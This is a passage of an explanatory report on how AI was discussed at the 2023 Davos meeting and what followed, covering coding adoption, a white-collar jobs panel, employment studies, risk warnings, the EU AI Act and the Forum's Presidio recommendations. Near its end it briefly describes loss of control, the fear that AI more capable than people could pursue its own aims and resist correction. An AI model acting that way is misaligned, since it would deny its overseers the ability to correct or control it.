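AI was much more prominent at the next meeting, in January 2024. Chan and Keaten called it "easily the biggest buzzword" in Davos. *Davos looks like an AI conference* (Oreskovic, 2024) cites a New York Times count of more than two dozen sessions directly about AI, at least twice AFP's figure for 2023. The Washington Post also described ChatGPT that month as the "breakout star" of the year before. The label is fair, but it's easy to assume that AI was as prominent in 2023 as it was in 2024.

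### Demos, money and code

By January 2024 Prince was warning of an "AI letdown". Everyone could build "cool demos", he told Reuters in a report on The Daily Herald's site, "but where's the real value?" Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia, thought businesses were "definitely not really ready" for chatbots, partly because nobody had a clear way to stop them making things up. About 90% of the 1,400 senior executives surveyed by Boston Consulting Group were either waiting for the technology to get past the hype or running only limited experiments, so most companies were moving more slowly than Maggioncalda's "very soon" had suggested.

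The value showed up first in programming. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the code base in September 2026. That figure comes from an AI-written summary of Anthropic's share filing, published on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). Both companies sell AI for programming, and their engineers are unusually quick to adopt it.

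GitHub, which hosts code for developers everywhere, gives a broader view. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents opened that many there in September 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that someone can review before it goes into a program. Agents opened more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. Because a request may change one line or thousands, this percentage doesn't measure agents' share of all code or of useful code.

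Prince's "junior programmer" now understates how much code AI can write, but it holds up better as a description of how people work with it. Engineers have to approve the AI-generated code in Google's 75% figure, as they would a junior's work, and the faster AI produces code, the more they have to check. Hale (2026), in *AI is helping coders save time*, reports that reviewing this code is already a burden.

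Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, in a market that barely existed two years earlier, and two suppliers took 70% of it, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). That answers part of Prince's question, because companies rarely spend that much on demos. But the $34 billion is revenue for the suppliers, whose profit depends on their computing costs. Customers gain only if the extra code earns or saves them more than they paid for it.

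The same figure can be used to judge Breyer's forecast. He set no date, so precision medicine may yet become AI's largest commercial use, but it would have to overtake programming, which has the advantage of faster testing. A programmer can often run code and see within minutes whether it works, whereas a company with a new test for early cancer may have to follow patients for years to show that it saves lives before it can persuade hospitals and insurers to pay.

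## What was said about jobs, risk and regulation, and what followed?

The Forum's panel on AI and white-collar jobs spoke to a standing-room crowd early on Friday 20 January, the last day of the meeting. The speakers expected AI to change most office work but disagreed about who would lose out. Earlier in the week, others had warned of biased decisions, disinformation and attacks on activists, and some had asked for rules. The European Union's AI Act, meant to be the first broad law on AI, was still a draft.

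### The jobs panel

Mihir Shukla's company, Automation Anywhere, sells software "bots" that do routine computer work, such as processing invoices. According to Global Geneva's *What’s the most exciting headline you can invent for WEF?* (2023), he said that bots could now do "anywhere from 15-70%" of the work people do in front of a computer. In principle, an office of 20 could then manage without three to 14 of its staff.

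Shukla did not expect employers to use bots that way. He said a mortgage lender that answers in three minutes instead of 30 days can process more loans and gain market share, but lenders can't all gain share at once. His better argument was that bots also do new work. He estimated that about a fifth of the 100 million processes his company ran had previously been impossible or too expensive, and he expected that share to reach 30 to 40% within three or four years. Such work need not displace anyone, though the estimate came from the company selling the bots.

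Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks. Radiologists have 26, he said, and besides reading scans they sometimes sedate patients and coordinate care with other doctors. He and his colleagues had examined 950 occupations and "did not find a single one where machine learning ran the table". He concluded that machines would not replace whole occupations on a large scale, and that companies would have to redesign work around the machines, as factories did with electricity. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity much.

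Brynjolfsson published that research with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock in 2018, so it assessed the machine learning of that time. It also does not establish how many people each occupation will need. If software takes over 40% of the work of ten clerks, six can do the rest, unless the cheaper service attracts more customers.

Martin Sorrell, who founded the advertising group WPP and was then running S4Capital, objected that this made the upper layers of a company sound safe, and said the "real issue" was how far up the value chain automation would go. The moderator, Ina Fried of Axios, joked that GPT was "a great CEO". Sorrell's own example, however, was about junior staff. He predicted that in five to seven years advertisers would no longer depend on "a 25-year-old media planner or buyer", and the big agency groups would lose their advantage in manpower. Sorrell had a commercial interest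 in this forecast because S4Capital competes with those groups.

Lauren Woodman of DataKind thought that automating processes mostly replaces people, and feared that commercial pressure would push companies to automate quickly and widen existing inequalities. She said that 83% of Americans are creditworthy but only 45% have the documents for a mortgage, and that the others need a person's help. Shukla replied that lenders had kept to profitable loans, and that AI could double their market. Cheaper processing helps borrowers whose loans were unprofitable, but it doesn't help those who lack the documents Woodman mentioned.

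Brynjolfsson expected wages to depend on how companies used AI. He said that tools that complement workers tend to raise pay, while tools that substitute for them tend to lower it. He also warned that language models "hallucinate" facts and that using them without "a human in the loop" to check the output would be "downright dangerous". But human checking has a weakness, because people who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to stop paying attention. In a story that Personnel Today also reported, Brynjolfsson said Google had put a safety driver in its driverless car, the driver got bored, and the company added a second person to watch the first. He preferred designs in which the human does the work and the machine steps in or makes suggestions.

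### What happened to the jobs

Call centres were his main example of the second design. The software firm Cresta supplied AI that suggested replies while a person talked to the customer, and the least experienced workers gained the most. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published a full study of such a system in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company had given the assistant to its customer-support agents in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. In data on 5,172 agents, the tool raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and weaker agents worked faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A likely explanation is that the software had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their habits.

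The study supports what he told the panel about productivity. He also said the system narrowed the wage gap, but the researchers did not set out to measure effects on wages or employment.

His later work on employment was less optimistic. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), written with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, analysed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

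Customer service is among the exposed occupations, so novices gain in one study and lose in the other. Both findings can be true, because a tool that quickly brings beginners up to standard makes each of them more productive and also lets a company hire fewer of them. Sorrell's example of the 25-year-old was therefore a better guide to what followed than his worry about senior staff. Fried had raised a related problem on the panel when she asked where experienced radiologists would come from if machines did most of the work that people learn from.

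How much of the 13% is due to AI remains in dispute. In the same years, interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom, and controlling for each firm's circumstances may not fully remove those effects. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing unusually fast. But young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force, so their losses could easily go unnoticed in the overall figures.

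By January 2026 the Forum's own language had become more pessimistic. It wrote of "enormous disruption in the jobs market" in World Economic Forum's *AI is a powerful economic engine*, a video from that year's meeting. Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* records that Brynjolfsson moderated a session there with Elizabeth Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, and the European commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis. World Economic Forum's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026) introduced the session by contrasting a possible 15% rise in labour output with warnings that 92 million jobs "could vanish globally by 2030". The contrast is misleading because the 92 million figure, published earlier in the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, was an estimate of losses from all major trends, including ageing and the shift to green energy. The Forum expected those trends to create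 170 million jobs.

### Warnings elsewhere in Davos

Hanzade Dogan, who chaired the Turkish online retailer Hepsiburada, told the panel on responsible investment that AI could make legal help and health care much cheaper. She also feared "the dystopia of our world" if people handled it badly, Axios reported, but she did not explain how that would happen.

Tom Siebel of the software company C3.ai, who was on the same panel, said his firm had turned down a large contract to help the US Army decide promotions. He was sure the system would recommend white men who had graduated from West Point, the army's officer academy. A model trained on past promotions learns which officers the army used to favour. Deleting race and sex from the records does not solve this, since the model can infer much of the same information from schools, postings and other details. Siebel may have been too certain, because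 engineers can test for such bias and reduce it. But his warning is more credible than most of the praise for AI that week, because he had refused revenue over it.

Brett Solomon, who ran the digital rights group Access Now, feared that attackers would use generative AI to impersonate activists and journalists and to write convincing phishing messages that trick people into giving away passwords. Brynjolfsson told the jobs panel that if disinformation costs nothing to produce, "the quantity tends to go to a very large number", and he wanted "control mechanisms" very soon. The same reasoning applies to these attacks, because an attacker can produce thousands of messages at almost no cost and a small campaign group has to check every suspicious one.

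On 19 January, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part in a discussion of AI's risks that GZERO Media produced with his company. Heather Wright, reporting from the World Economic Forum for iStart, quoted him on hackers and disinformation but did not say whether he was speaking at that discussion. He expected AI to help people fight disinformation as well as create it.

The sponsorship matters because producers can influence who speaks and what they discuss. Two of the four speakers, Smith and GZERO's Ian Bremmer, led the organisations behind the programme, and Microsoft announced its new investment in OpenAI four days later. The panel did include people from outside Microsoft, such as Eileen Donahoe, a former American ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council. But the dangers Smith described in his quoted remarks came from other people misusing the technology. A rival or a regulator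 might have asked whether Microsoft was selling it too soon.

Neither Global Geneva's long account of the jobs panel nor the World Economic Forum's round-up of technology sessions mentions loss of control, the fear that AI more capable than people could pursue its own aims and resist correction. The jobs panel came closest to the subject when Sorrell, asking about employment, brought up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task. Brynjolfsson replied that it was "still a ways off". Many Davos conversations are private, so people may have discussed the danger without reporters present.

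The subject had reached the main stage by January 2024, when Chinese premier Li Qiang said that humans must control machines, according to Cheddar. Even then, fake content and lost jobs got more attention than "far-off fears of the technology ending humanity", according to the Washington Post report on IOL. In 2026 the Forum held a session called "The Day After AGI" with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth* (2026) reports that the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi criticised the usual way of making AI follow human values, in which developers train models on the whole internet and then patch the harmful behaviour. She said they should explore teaching values from the start.

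### The state of regulation

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and requiring checks on others, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly, because the same program can write a poem or rank applicants. EU governments had agreed their version in December 2022, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. Two weeks after Davos, *Exclusive-ChatGPT in spotlight as EU’s Breton bats for tougher AI rules* (Foo and Mukherjee, 2023) reported the first comments on ChatGPT by a senior Brussels official. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, said the proposed rules would address ChatGPT's risks.

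Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, was the politician on the Forum's generative AI panel. The Forum's round-up quotes the artist Refik Anadol from that session and Wright quotes Sony's Hiroaki Kitano, but neither quotes Barrot. In April he answered a parliamentary question from Saulignac (2023) by distinguishing uses of AI that would require audits and declarations of transparency from uses that the law would allow without them. That spring he also opposed both a moratorium and a ban like Italy's, though he thought ChatGPT broke EU privacy law, according to Techzine's *French Digital Minister*. He later called the European Parliament's version of the AI Act "excessive" because it might stop European companies from building rivals to ChatGPT, according to AI Business' *France*.

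Benjamin Larsen, who worked on AI at the Forum, wanted "a clear AI governance framework based on clear principles", according to Convergencia Latina. The same article describes a consensus in Davos on regulating AI, but it doesn't say who shared that view or which rules they supported.

In *2022 was a big year for AI development*, Kay Firth-Butterfield (2023), the Forum's head of AI, wrote that companies had adopted AI more slowly than expected because they were waiting for governments to regulate it. On this view regulation would speed up adoption, which may explain its appeal to a business audience. She also discussed facial recognition by police and San Francisco's abandoned plan to let officers use lethal robots, and argued that citizens should have a say. Her episode for EqualAI reviewing the week was titled "Should we hit 'pause' on generative AI?". Its description mentions the technology's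 limits and investors' responsibilities, but no plan for a pause. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposed one in an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

### From Davos to the Presidio

From 26 to 28 April 2023, the Forum held a summit on generative AI at its centre in the Presidio, San Francisco. More than 100 people attended. Klaus Schwab called for action "before the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes" in *Breaking Down Barriers* (World Economic Forum, 2023). In June, the organisers published 30 recommendations in *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (World Economic Forum, 2023).

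Recommendation 13, the most demanding, calls for step-by-step reviews of AI models before and after release, similar to clinical trials, with an independent auditor or international agency in charge. It adds that licensing "could be used". Under Recommendation 21, policy-makers need only "consider devoting efforts" to a global initiative on AI governance. Others cover labelling AI-made content, testing systems for weaknesses with teams of varied backgrounds, and copyright. None proposes a pause, even though Pascale Fung, one of the summit's chairs, said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that companies were deploying systems too fast.

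The steering committee's membership may explain some of this caution. Six of its eight members worked for Meta, Google or Sony. The other two were academics, one of them Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the open letter. Bengio and Meta's Yann LeCun, who publicly rejected a pause, both had to agree to the document, so it was unlikely to call for one.

On 15 June the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, officials and researchers, to put such recommendations into practice. The announcement included endorsements from executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, all of which sell or develop AI systems (World Economic Forum, 2023). The Alliance grew to more than 250 people from over 200 organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Press Conference*. Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023) reports that a governance summit that November drew over 200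 participants. The Forum published three papers under the Alliance's name at Davos in January 2024 (World Economic Forum, 2024), and later that year it published a guide for governments, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024).

The Forum's Global Risks Report, which ranks dangers by surveying experts each autumn, shows how quickly opinion moved:

| Edition | Top risk over two years | Where AI stood |
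|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cost of living | Not a separate risk; part of "frontier technologies", outside the top ten |
| 2024 | Misinformation and disinformation | Sixth over ten years |
| 2026 | Geoeconomic confrontation | 30th over two years, fifth over ten |

The experts surveyed for the 2023 edition answered in September and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so their ranking is not evidence that Davos ignored it. The gap between 30th and fifth in 2026 suggests that respondents expected most of the harm from AI to come later.

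### How much did the Forum influence?

Much of this followed the January meeting but did not result from it. The Forum already had a Global AI Action Alliance of more than 100 companies, governments and other bodies before ChatGPT appeared, and it presented the new Alliance as building on the San Francisco summit. ChatGPT's success was sufficient reason for both the summit and the new Alliance. Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT that spring and the EU's revisions to its draft law did not depend on the Davos meeting either.

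The dates are also evidence against the Forum having influenced the AI Act. Wery (2023) reported in *Intelligence artificielle* that by May 2023 the European Parliament had a compromise text, with a final vote due in June. Parliament voted on 14 June, a day before the Alliance existed. EU negotiators reached a deal in December, and the law came into force in August 2024. At Davos in January 2024, UN secretary-general António Guterres complained that people there had "exhaustively discussed" AI and the climate, but the world still had no effective strategy for either. One obstacle was rivalry between the United States and China, which the Forum had no power to remove.

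There is a better case for the Forum as a place where people meet. Kitano was on the generative AI panel and then joined the Presidio steering committee. Larsen helped write the recommendations, and Firth-Butterfield contributed to them as head of the technology centre in Texas that the Forum had launched during Davos. Officials from Singapore, Brazil and Denmark also contributed, as did the head of the Forum's affiliated centre in Rwanda. At the 2024 meeting, Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, announced a summit on what AI would mean for African economies. The Rwandan centre co-hosted it in Kigali in April 2025.
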